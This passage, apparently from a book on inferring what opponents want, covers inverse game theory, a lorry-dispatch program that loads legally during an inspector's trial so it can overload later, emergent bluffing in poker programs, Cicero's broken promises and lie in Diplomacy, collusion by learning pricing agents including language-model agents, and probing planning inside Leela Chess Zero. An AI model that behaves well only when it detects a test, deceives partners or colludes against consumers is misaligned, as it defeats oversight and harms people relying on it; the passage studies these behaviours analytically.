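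In the inspection game, noise of this kind means that the program's play again reflects how much it gains from overloading. If η is 1 for both players, solving their two equations together shows that the program overloads on 18.5 percent of days when the gain is 2 and on 25.6 percent when it is 4. Inspections rise from 43.5 to 50.6 percent.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use such equations to infer payoffs from behaviour in zero-sum games. If one player has m actions and the other n, their log-odds provide m + n − 2 equations. With three actions each, there are four equations, too few to determine the nine payoffs. The researchers therefore assume that the payoffs depend on a small number of known features with unknown weights. They prove that the weights have a unique solution exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights.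 When there are fewer equations, the method gives a set of possible payoffs.

Liao and colleagues assume η is known, but an observer rarely knows how careful an opponent is. The log-odds depend only on the product of η and the payoffs, so doubling all the payoffs and halving η has no observable effect. The observer therefore can't tell from the play whether an opponent is careful with little at stake or careless with a lot at stake.

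In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate players' payoffs and rationality together. They express rationality as a temperature, τ = 1/η, and an observer can infer only the payoff weights divided by τ from the players' behaviour. To separate the two, they assume the observer knows the overall size of the weights. If the true size is 5 and τ is 2, the ratio has size 2.5. An observer who wrongly assumed a size of 1 would calculate τ as 1/2.5 = 0.4 and think the players much more careful than they are.

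The estimated relative weights can still be accurate when the assumed size is wrong. In a simulated game with 20 actions on each side, Virk and colleagues varied the assumed size from a tenth to ten times the true value, and the error in the relative weights stayed low. So an observer may be able to learn that an opponent cares three times as much about territory as about losses without learning how much it cares about either. The method fails if the players choose all their actions equally often. It also assumes the same temperature for both players, which seems doubtful in a match between a person and a machine.

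Short-sightedness can also be mistaken for a difference in goals. A program may overload its lorries because its objective ignores fines, or because the fines arrive months later and it gives little weight to costs that far ahead. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, by Cade Armstrong (not Mindermann's co-author Stuart Armstrong), Park and colleagues (2024), estimates each player's foresight along with its objective. It multiplies a cost that arises t steps ahead by γᵗ, so if γ is one half, a fine of 6 that is three steps away counts as only 0.75. The method guesses γ and the objective, calculates how the players would then move, and adjusts the guess to bring those moves closer to the observed ones. The researchers tested it on data including simulated delivery robots and records of people walking, cycling and driving. On average, its errors in predicting paths were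 over 33 percent smaller than those of the methods they compared it with. This is some evidence that the players differed in foresight, although another combination of goal and foresight might have predicted the paths equally well.

### Choosing what to observe

The inspector can choose a rate of inspection, keep to it for a while and see how the program responds, without waiting for equilibrium. Suppose he weighs 20 percent of the lorries and finds that 60 percent of those are overloaded. If η is 1, the log-odds of overloading, about 0.4, must equal 0.8 times the gain minus 0.2 times the penalty. Many combinations of gain and penalty satisfy this, including the three below.

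| Gain if he misses it | Penalty if he catches it | Overloading when he weighs 20% | Overloading when he weighs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 60% | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 56% |

A few weeks at 50 percent would probably distinguish between the three rows. More days at 20 percent would only make the 60 percent figure more precise.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. They study a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy, which may be a mixed strategy, and a follower responds to it with the kind of noise described above. The leader needs only an estimate of the follower's reward that is good enough to choose a policy by. The researchers therefore measure how much worse the leader does by planning with the estimate than by planning with the follower's true reward.

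By their lemma, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy may not reveal its goal, however long the leader watches. The proof uses two games that look identical to the leader. Suppose the inspector divides his time equally between a north road and a south road, and the lorry also uses each road half the time. The program may be avoiding him, or it may be seeking him out, perhaps because a weighed lorry gets a certificate that saves time later. With his time split equally, neither road has an advantage for the program, so it chooses evenly in both cases.

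Now suppose he wants the lorry on the north road, where it does less damage. He should stand on the north road if the program seeks him out and on the south road if it avoids him. With payoffs like those in the proof and η at 2, the right choice puts the lorry on the north road 73 percent of the time and the wrong one 27 percent. He can't determine from his records which choice is right, however far back they go. In this example, the lemma implies that no method using only those records can guarantee a better than even chance of coming within about 13 percentage points of the best result. Bergerault and his co-authors prove the lemma by constructing such a pair of games for any policy the leader might have stuck to. They also cite a finding by Freihaut and Ramponi that observed play sometimes isn't enough to determine even whether the players are rivals or partners.

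The leader can remedy this by varying its own policy. Bergerault and colleagues propose a method that begins with a warm-up phase, in which the leader tries a planned range of policies. After that, the leader repeatedly finds the reward that makes the follower's responses so far most likely, works out which policy would produce the most informative response, and plays that policy next. The leader's loss from imperfect knowledge then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of responses after the warm-up, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the loss. They also show that in some games no method can improve on this rate, even if it chooses its policies adaptively.

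The warm-up that the proof requires grows exponentially with η. This makes sense because a follower with a high η rarely takes the worse option, and the frequency of such mistakes reveals how much worse that option is. However, in the researchers' main test, the method did about as well without a warm-up.

That test simulates poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark built from records of elephant movements. The park is a grid with 23 places that poachers can reach, and the rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules. A simulated poacher prefers places with more animals, and full patrol coverage reduces a place's value to the poacher by two thirds. The method has to infer these preferences from where the poacher goes.

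The researchers compared the method with choosing patrols at random and with methods that watch poachers respond to a single expert patrol. For the rangers' original objective, it did about as well as the best of these rivals, which could learn from an expert patrol. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers ten new sets of priorities and let them plan with what they had already learned. Rangers who use a single patrol policy learn how poachers respond to that policy, which may be enough until the rangers' priorities change. But the poachers in this test were simulated and followed exactly the response rule that the method assumes, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work on real poachers.

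### An opponent that knows it is being studied

Each simulated poacher responds to today's patrol without accounting for future consequences. A real opponent may realise that its response will affect how the other side treats it later, and so respond differently.

Suppose the inspector doesn't know whether overloading is worth 2 or 4 to the program. For simplicity, suppose the program makes no mistakes. He runs a 20-day trial in which he weighs 30 percent of the lorries. At that rate, a program with a gain of 2 loses an average of 0.4 a day by overloading, while one with a gain of 4 gains an average of 1 a day. If the loads in the trial are legal, he will keep the rate at 30 percent for the next 200 days. If he catches the program overloading, he will raise the rate to 45 percent, which is enough to deter either program.

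A program with a gain of 4 that optimises only for the current day will overload throughout the trial, earn about 20 and face 45 percent afterwards. A program with the same gain that plans further ahead will load legally for 20 days and then overload for 200, earning about 200. The inspector will conclude from the trial that this second program gains little from overloading. If he uses one of the statistical methods above, a longer trial will only make him more confident of this. Those methods assume that each response reflects what the program gains from it at the time, but the second program loads legally during the trial in order to earn more afterwards.

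If he thinks a tempted program would certainly pretend, legal loads in the trial are no evidence either way, because both programs would produce them. If he thinks it would pretend half the time, legal loads double the odds that the gain is only 2. The value of the evidence therefore depends on his judgement of how far ahead the opponent thinks and what it knows about the trial, and he may know least about these things. The mouse that ran away from the cheese raised the same problem, because the meaning of its detour depended on whether it knew the other mouse was watching. Rucker and colleagues suggest that someone who has identified an opponent as too aggressive could lay a trap for it, but an opponent that expected this could pretend to be aggressive and then attack where there is no trap.

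The inspector can make pretending unprofitable by raising the rate as soon as he catches the program. At 30 percent, he will take 3.3 days on average to catch a program that overloads every day. By then it will have earned about 3.3, when it could have earned 20 by overloading during the trial. Because a trial that looks unusual mostly tests how the program behaves in trials, he can also avoid announcing it and vary his inspections so often that the program can't tell a test from an ordinary week.

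The noise in the earlier models gives a patient opponent some cover, however. If η is 1, the inspector expects a program with a gain of 2 to overload on 40 percent of days when he weighs 30 percent of the lorries. A program with a gain of 4 could limit itself to exactly that and earn 0.4 a day. Catching it from time to time would prove nothing, and no amount of data would expose it, because it would behave just like the program it was imitating. The inspector would be wrong about its goal but right about how it behaves. He would find out the difference only when something made the pretence too expensive to keep up, such as a single delivery on which overloading was worth 40. (Whether a system could come to pretend in this way without anyone planning it is part of the wider question about bluffing.)

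Another approach is to choose a policy that works whatever the opponent's goal is, without trying to learn it. Bergerault and colleagues contrast their work with research of this kind, on robust play against unknown or hostile opponents. If the inspector is sure that overloading is worth no more than 4, weighing 41 percent of the lorries will deter a program that makes no mistakes. For a gain of 2, 26 percent would have been enough, so he loses at most 0.15 a day by not knowing the gain. At 41 percent, both programs load legally every day, so he never gets evidence about which one he faces.

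## Can bluffing or collusion arise without anyone planning it?

A dispatch program that loads its lorries legally during a trial so that it can overload them later is in effect bluffing. An inspector who found out would probably assume that somebody had planned it, because bluffing seems to need a mind that wants to mislead another. We can check that assumption with poker, because in a small enough version of the game we can work out how often to bluff from the stakes alone.

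### A bluff calculated from the stakes

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn (1950) reduced poker to two players and three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts one unit into the pot (the ante) and draws a card. The first player can bet one more unit or pass, and after a pass the second player has the same choice. Anyone facing a bet can call it by paying one unit, or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

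Suppose the first player passes and the second bets. The first player's decision is easy with the 3, which always wins, and with the 1, which always loses. With the 2, it depends on how likely the bet is to be a bluff. Calling costs 1 and can win the 3 units in the pot. If q is the probability that the bettor has the 1, then compared with folding, calling gains on average

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1,

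so it breaks even when q is one quarter.

The second player should always bet with the 3. Let b be the probability of betting with the 1. When the first player holds the 2, the second player is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3, so a bet is a bluff with probability b/(1 + b), which is one quarter when b is one third. If the second player bluffed more often, the first player could profit by always calling with the 2; if less often, by always folding it, and the 3 would never win an extra unit from it. Kuhn showed that one third is the only optimal rate for the second player, who can then expect to win at least 1/18 of a unit per hand. His table of payoffs also implies that a second player who never bluffs can expect to lose 1/18 of a unit per hand against the best counter-strategy.

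This calculation uses the deal, the payoffs and what each player could gain by changing strategy, but nothing about what the opponent thinks. Against a perfect opponent, a bluff earns no more than passing, because the opponent folds one time in three and the 2 units won then only offset the 1 unit lost each of the other two times. As in rock-paper-scissors, the player has a reason to follow the policy but no reason to bluff on this hand rather than the next.

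The solution can also include a trap, in which the first player passes with the 3 and then calls if the opponent bets. The first player can do this at any rate and still play optimally, as long as they bet with the 1 a third as often as with the 3. An opponent who lost two units this way would probably feel that they had been deliberately trapped.

Kuhn also solved the game for other stakes, so we can test where a program's bluffs come from by changing the stakes. If the bet is half the ante, the second player should bluff one time in five. If it is one and a half times the ante, the rate is three in seven. When the bet reaches twice the ante, the bluffs disappear. At those stakes the first player always passes with the 3 and calls later, so half of all bluffs are sure to be called. A bluff that succeeds at most half the time and risks at least as much as the pot contains can't make a profit.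 If a program learned the game afresh at each of these stakes and its bluffing followed the same pattern, it would be responding to the payoffs.

A program that has a model of its opponent should adjust how often it bluffs. It should always bluff against somebody who folds every 2, and never against somebody who always calls. A program that bluffs one time in three against both of them isn't using what it could have learned about either. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which is about training a poker program to exploit weak play, uses Kuhn's solution as a reference opponent.

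### How Libratus and Pluribus came to bluff

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so it can't be solved in a few pages. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Brown and Sandholm describe Libratus, a program that beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. Libratus used no records of human play and computed its basic strategy by playing against itself in a simplified version of the game, which treats similar hands alike and might round a $101 bet to $100.

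In each simulated hand, one side tries every available action and compares each result with the average result of its current policy. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the action's regret. When it next reaches the same decision, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

Kuhn's game is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the program holds the 1 after a pass, starts by betting half the time, and afterwards chooses actions in proportion to their total regret, ignoring negative totals. In the first hand the opponent folds the 2. Betting wins 1 and passing would lose 1, so betting half the time averages 0, and the regrets are 1 for betting and −1 for passing. The program will therefore bet next time. If it then meets the 3 twice in a row, it loses 2 each time when passing would have lost only 1. The regret for passing rises to 0 and then to 1,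 and the program goes back to betting half the time. The opponent adjusts in the same way, and over many hands the program's average rate of bluffing with the 1 settles near one third.

During the match, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the later rounds of betting as it reached them. Earlier programs had done this by assuming that the opponent would follow the precomputed strategy, so an opponent could exploit them by switching to another. Libratus instead searched for a strategy that would leave the opponent roughly no better off than before, whatever strategy they used. It also used the professionals' bets to select which missing parts of the simplified game to fill in, and calculated a strategy for those parts.

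Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, plays against five opponents at once. Theory is much less useful there, because an equilibrium strategy no longer has the guarantees it has in a two-player zero-sum game. *Let's Read*, an online commentary on the paper, quotes the researchers' view that the goal should be a program that consistently beats people, whatever its theoretical status. Pluribus, too, computed the core of its strategy by playing copies of itself.

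According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Pluribus looks a few moves ahead and then assumes that each player will continue in one of four ways. These are the precomputed strategy and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. This is a very simple model of the opponents, since the four options are the same for every player.

Pluribus, a program developed by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, came out ahead after 10,000 hands of poker against professionals, playing five at a time from a pool of 13. Carnegie Mellon published a video in which it makes "a massive bluff against pro players...and wins". The designers had supplied the rules and the aim of winning chips, but they didn't have to write in the bluffing, which came from optimising that specification. Spectators might well think that the program had judged the professionals' nerve.

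### Cicero's broken promises

Bluffing in words is harder to explain this way. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players controlling European powers negotiate before submitting their moves, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that negotiates in ordinary English, and presented it as largely honest. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

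Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, accused CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, of premeditated deception, broken deals and "bald-faced lies". In one game, as France, it made a commitment that they argued it had never intended to keep. It won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, as Austria, it attacked Russia despite an agreement not to. It also led a human player to believe it had a girlfriend.

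These three examples may have different causes. The attack on Russia needn't involve any plan to deceive. Suppose Austria's best move in spring is to leave Russia alone, and the program promises to do so and plans to keep its promise. By autumn the armies have moved, and when the program recalculates, attacking Russia is now the better move. Unless something in the program gives weight to its earlier promise, it will attack, and Russia will see this as a betrayal.

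Cicero's broken promise was premeditated only if the moves it intended when it sent the message already contradicted that message. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) explain in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero first settles on a set of moves and then generates messages based on them. A record of its intended moves at the time of the promise would therefore be much better evidence of premeditation than the promise and the later attack.

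Imitation of the training data would explain Cicero's lie about a girlfriend as well as a deliberate strategy would. Its language model had learned from messages between human players, and people mention their girlfriends. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it more, but even if it did, that isn't evidence that the program lied for that purpose.

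Meta's account and the charge against it therefore attribute the same behaviour to different causes. If Cicero was honest when it made its promises, the designers had linked its messages to its intended moves, and it betrayed other players because it later optimised its moves again. If it planned the betrayals, either its search had found them before it made the promises, or it had learned in training to mislead people, whatever the designers wanted. Park and colleagues relied mainly on examples from transcripts, which show the messages and the moves but not what moves the program planned in between.

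Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure deception instead of relying on examples. They counted a commitment as broken whenever a player promised an action that wasn't among that player's final orders. They treated this as deception even if the player had changed plans and not mentioned it, because the listener had still relied on something false. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect on the listener, but it can't show that the player planned to deceive. To find the promises, they trained a program on thousands of annotated messages, and the program sometimes misreads what players write.

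They then ran two dozen games with human players, who also marked messages they considered lies. Cicero won nearly every game but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. The players could also reliably tell which player was Cicero. The lower rate of deception gives Meta some support, but Diplomacy players often deceive each other, so being more honest than the average player is a low standard.

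Another experiment bears on whether Cicero wins by deceiving. In 180 games between copies of the program, the researchers let three of the seven players send messages. Some sent normal English, some only messages about moves, and others random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best kind added 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards winning), and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. If random messages work about as well as negotiation, deception can't be the main reason the program wins these games. However, people may be easier to mislead than copies of Cicero, so lies may still have helped it in the games Park and colleagues examined.

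### Two programs that learned to charge more

Firms collude when they jointly keep their prices above the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing programs could learn to do this by themselves. They simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. Each firm's program chose one of 15 prices in every period. With the demand they assumed, the profits per period are as follows.

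| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| First firm charges 1.66, second 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Both firms earn more when they both charge 1.92 than when they both charge the competitive price of 1.47, but at 1.92 each would earn even more by undercutting the other. In a single period, the equilibrium is the competitive price.

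The programs worked like the table program in the counter game. Each had 3,375 entries, one for every combination of the last two prices and its own next price, and its only reward was its own profit. The programs couldn't communicate and had no information about demand or instructions about the rival. They tried prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. Profits in the next period counted 95 percent as much as profits in the current one.

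Over a wide range of learning settings, the programs' profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the average was 85 percent. It fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

High prices don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. So once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about 1.54, however large the forced cut was. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more profit afterwards than it had gained from the cut.

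In the table, undercutting the monopoly price gains a firm 0.07 once, while a single period at competitive prices costs it 0.12, or slightly less after discounting. Even a response as mild as one period of competitive prices is therefore enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

Calvano and colleagues interpreted the response as punishment, and they had other evidence for this. When they made the programs more short-sighted, so that next period's profit counted only 35 percent as much as the current period's, the gain in profits fell from 85 to 16 percent. Programs with no memory of past prices, which couldn't punish anything, also made only modest gains. And after a small forced price cut, both programs went below the imposed price. The researchers argued that this makes sense as part of a punishment, but that a system drifting back to its resting point wouldn't do it.

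If this is right, the programs found a strategy of threats by optimising their own profits, without their designers requesting or programming it.

### Is the price war a punishment?

One objection is that the programs learn far too slowly to matter. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle down, which is 97 years for a firm that changes its price every hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but pointed out that prices started to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that most of these experiments use this one learning method, Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widespread in real pricing.

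The result also depends on how the programs learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied short-sighted programs that also updated the entries for prices they hadn't charged, by working out what those prices would have earned. Competition then drove prices down to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that what matters is how a program explores, and that programs which explore at random, as theirs had, learn genuinely collusive strategies.

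Prices can also stay high without punishment. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes spontaneous coupling, in which two programs' learning becomes statistically linked and this supports high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) challenges the common view that programs which reach high prices without threats must be poor at maximising profit.

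In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the most thorough check of the original experiment, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, stopped the learning and repeated the forced price cut. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, so the original finding is solid. When they then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs.

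Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a rule that punishes every departure from the agreed price would also do this, though it seems a strange way to run a cartel. But they found a simpler explanation for the return to high prices. Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 possible pairs of prices eventually lead to the same high prices (or the same cycle of prices), so prices return after any disturbance, whatever caused it. Calvano and colleagues had noticed much the same pattern in 92 percent of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation.

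If each program had learned to punish undercutting, it should be able to do so with a new partner too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs and measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The average price was 0.67 with the original partner and 0.13 with a new one. They also tested the programs against a scripted opponent that charges a high price until the program undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Of the programs tested, 77 percent undercut it within four periods.

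Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso question whether the threat works. A single undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of their pairs, which agrees with the original experiment. But the best possible plan against each partner, which may involve undercutting repeatedly, earned 17.5 percent more on average than the program's actual play. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half their sessions were in equilibrium along the path of play and that the programs could hardly be exploited. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this earlier check considered only one-step departures. They had also trained their own programs under a slightly different regime. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4 percent, but five pairs is a small sample for settling this disagreement.

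The forced price cut still shows that undercutting once is usually unprofitable, but it is much weaker evidence that either program has a rule for punishing its rival. Each program optimised its profits against a rival that was also changing, and together they arrived at responses that lead back to high prices. The collusion is then a property of the pair, and someone who examined only one program might find nothing that counts as a plan to collude.

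Some of these conclusions may apply only to small tables of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, refining the price grid from 15 to 200 prices reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.23. Some evidence also comes from real markets, although it doesn't reveal the mechanism. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research finding that pricing software raised petrol stations' margins only where they had competitors nearby. If the software had merely helped stations understand their customers, margins should have risen for isolated stations as well.

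### When a language model sets the price

Language models weaken the objection about slow learning, because a firm can give one a description of its business and have it set prices straight away. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the first experiments on such agents tested whether collusion would still appear without the long training that Q-learning needs. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran those experiments and reported that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions considerably affected how far prices rose above that level.

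Language models can collude by dividing markets as well as by coordinating prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language models with a memory of earlier rounds ran simulated firms that sold several goods in the same markets. The firms came to specialise and divide the markets between them, although they could not communicate directly.

These agents had already been trained on text that includes economics textbooks and news reports about cartels, so an agent that avoids a price war may be applying advice it has read. As with the models that recognised Nim in disguise, the outcome doesn't show whether the agent worked out the strategy or remembered it. The wording of the instructions also affects the prices, so whoever wrote the instructions may have contributed to the collusion without intending to.

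*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises the practical concern that most studies give firms identical or nearly identical agents. Real competitors use different models, private instructions and different information. Two copies of one model might settle on the same high price just because they respond alike to the same situation. Tests with different models would help distinguish this from a strategy that accounts for the rival's reactions.

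### Pricing software and the law

Whether sellers have broken competition law depends mostly on whether they agreed, not on whether their programs learned to punish. *Learning to Charge More* explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, even when autonomous programs that never communicate set high prices. The cases that had reached American courts involved the usual agreement between people. In the Topkins case, for example, poster sellers on Amazon had agreed on prices and then written code to carry out the agreement.

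A harder case arises when competitors use the same supplier's software. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled on a complaint against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. It held that the separate licences did not in themselves restrain competition between the hotels, which remained free to reject the recommended prices.

Since January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm", meaning software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends. Lawsuits are easier to begin, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. But without coercion, the claimant still has to show there was an agreement, so two firms whose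 separately trained programs learned to charge high prices would probably not be breaking this law.

Some economists think the law should focus on the programs themselves. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for lowering them. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), which he wrote with Calvano and colleagues, called for a change of policy on programs that learn collusive pricing without human involvement. Under Harrington's definition, a regulator would test a program's responses, much as the forced price cut does.

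This is difficult to apply because that test is disputed. *Learning to Charge More* proves that high prices can persist without punishment, so a regulator who looked for punishment would miss them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes the opposing view that high prices harm consumers, whatever strategies or learning methods produce them. A law based on prices alone wouldn't require proof that anyone had a plan, but it would have to define which prices are too high, and it might penalise a firm whose program had only adapted to its market.

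Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that regulators could disturb the pairings instead, for example by bringing in new competitors or having firms retrain their programs. In their simulations with learning switched off, changing partners alone brought prices most of the way down. But programs that keep learning can partly recover. When Calvano and colleagues gave theirs new partners, the gain in profits dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then rose again over tens of thousands of periods.

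## Can a plan be found inside a system?

Each of Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs is a table of labelled numbers, so anyone can look up how it will respond to a price cut. A neural network also consists of numbers, often many millions, but they have no labels. It passes a position through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations and have begun to find plans in them.

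A network has an internal plan only if its activations represent moves it hasn't made yet, in a form that somebody can read out, and altering that representation changes the present move accordingly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add that the system must evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The search program in the counter game meets all these conditions, and the rule program meets none.

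### Reading activations and changing them

The usual tool for looking for a plan inside a network is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. Researchers run the network on thousands of positions, record its activations and later moves, and train the probe to predict the moves from the activations. If the probe also predicts moves well on new positions, the activations contain information about what the network will do.

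However, a probe can succeed by computing the answer itself. Suppose a program for the counter game always takes one counter but stores the size of the pile in its activations. A powerful probe could learn to divide that size by four and so identify the winning move in every position, although the program never does this division. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and train the same kind of probe on a control, such as the position alone or an untrained copy of the network.

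A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. To check whether it uses a piece of information, researchers run a counterfactual test inside the network, changing some of its activations partway through the calculation and letting it finish. Cruz (2025) points out in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that this test can miss effects spread over many components.

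### Two turns ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. Nobody programmed the network to look ahead, yet it plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

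The network might do this by recognising familiar patterns, so the researchers chose positions where that was unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a much smaller network could solve. Of the rest, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and where the opponent's reply was easy to predict. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

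Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test whether h4 mattered to the decision to put the knight on g6. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move but the smaller network's preferences barely changed. They then ran Leela on the original position while copying in one square's activations from the altered position. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing those for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37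 percent.

The researchers also traced how the information travels. Leela's attention heads copy information from one square to another, and one head often copied it from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the same head's 4,095 other connections together. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers could block the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, so that the network couldn't compute what the rook would do there. Such blocks lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

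A probe that started from the square of the first move predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in the positions tested, but those positions were unusual. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other tested positions.

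### Longer lines and the opponent's replies

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only somewhat better than on an untrained network. The mechanism also varied with the position. The head that Jenner and colleagues found was most important when checkmate was near, while another was more active in other positions. A search program written by hand would normally apply the same procedure to both kinds of position.

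Cruz also found signs that the network compares different lines of play. He selected 609 positions in which Leela gave about equal weight to two good moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

The evidence about the opponent's moves is weaker. Probes could read out some of the replies, but disturbing the squares where only the opponent's moves landed had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice. Jenner and colleagues had found a similar result and suggested that the replies in their positions might be too obvious to matter. So a beaten player who says "it knew I would take the knight" may be right that the network represented the capture, but these experiments don't show that it weighed the capture against other replies.

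Cruz accepts that he can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. If the knight sacrifice and the rook move often occurred together in training, the network might have learned them as a unit, and disturbing the rook's square would then disrupt the sacrifice too. He suggests testing networks on chess with slightly different rules. If a network adapted, its play would be hard to explain by memorised pairs of moves. But failure would prove little, as in the reversed counter game, unless the network could take in the new rules.

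### A checkmate computed but not played

Leela doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each layer straight to the part of the network that chooses moves, to see what Leela would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the first choice at some earlier layer but not at the last. Nearly half of the winning lines in these puzzles ended in checkmate.

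When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, they found that Leela's look-ahead worked much as usual. Probes could read out the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that Leela solved. But 87 percent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in most cases Leela played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the last layers had a learned preference for safe play, so they altered the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 failures but caused 129 new ones, so the preference for safe play is sometimes useful.

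The objective doesn't explain this preference. In training, Leela's network learns to match the moves that the search examines most often in games the engine plays against itself. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the unsolved puzzles, it devoted an average of 93 percent of its effort to the correct move. Training would therefore have favoured the sacrifice if these positions had come up. The preference was probably sensible in the training games and carried over to positions where it is harmful, much as the CoinRun network ran past the coin. Unlike Dr. Nim's equalizer, Leela wasn't designed to let opponents off, though an opponent who escaped checkmate this way might think it had.

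An investigator who had decoded only the middle layers would have found a plan to sacrifice a piece and predicted the wrong move. Finding a plan somewhere in the network isn't enough to conclude that a move was part of it.

### Paths on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million steps. Its designers had given it no search procedure and no explicit model of how boxes move. The network performs three rounds of computation before each step.

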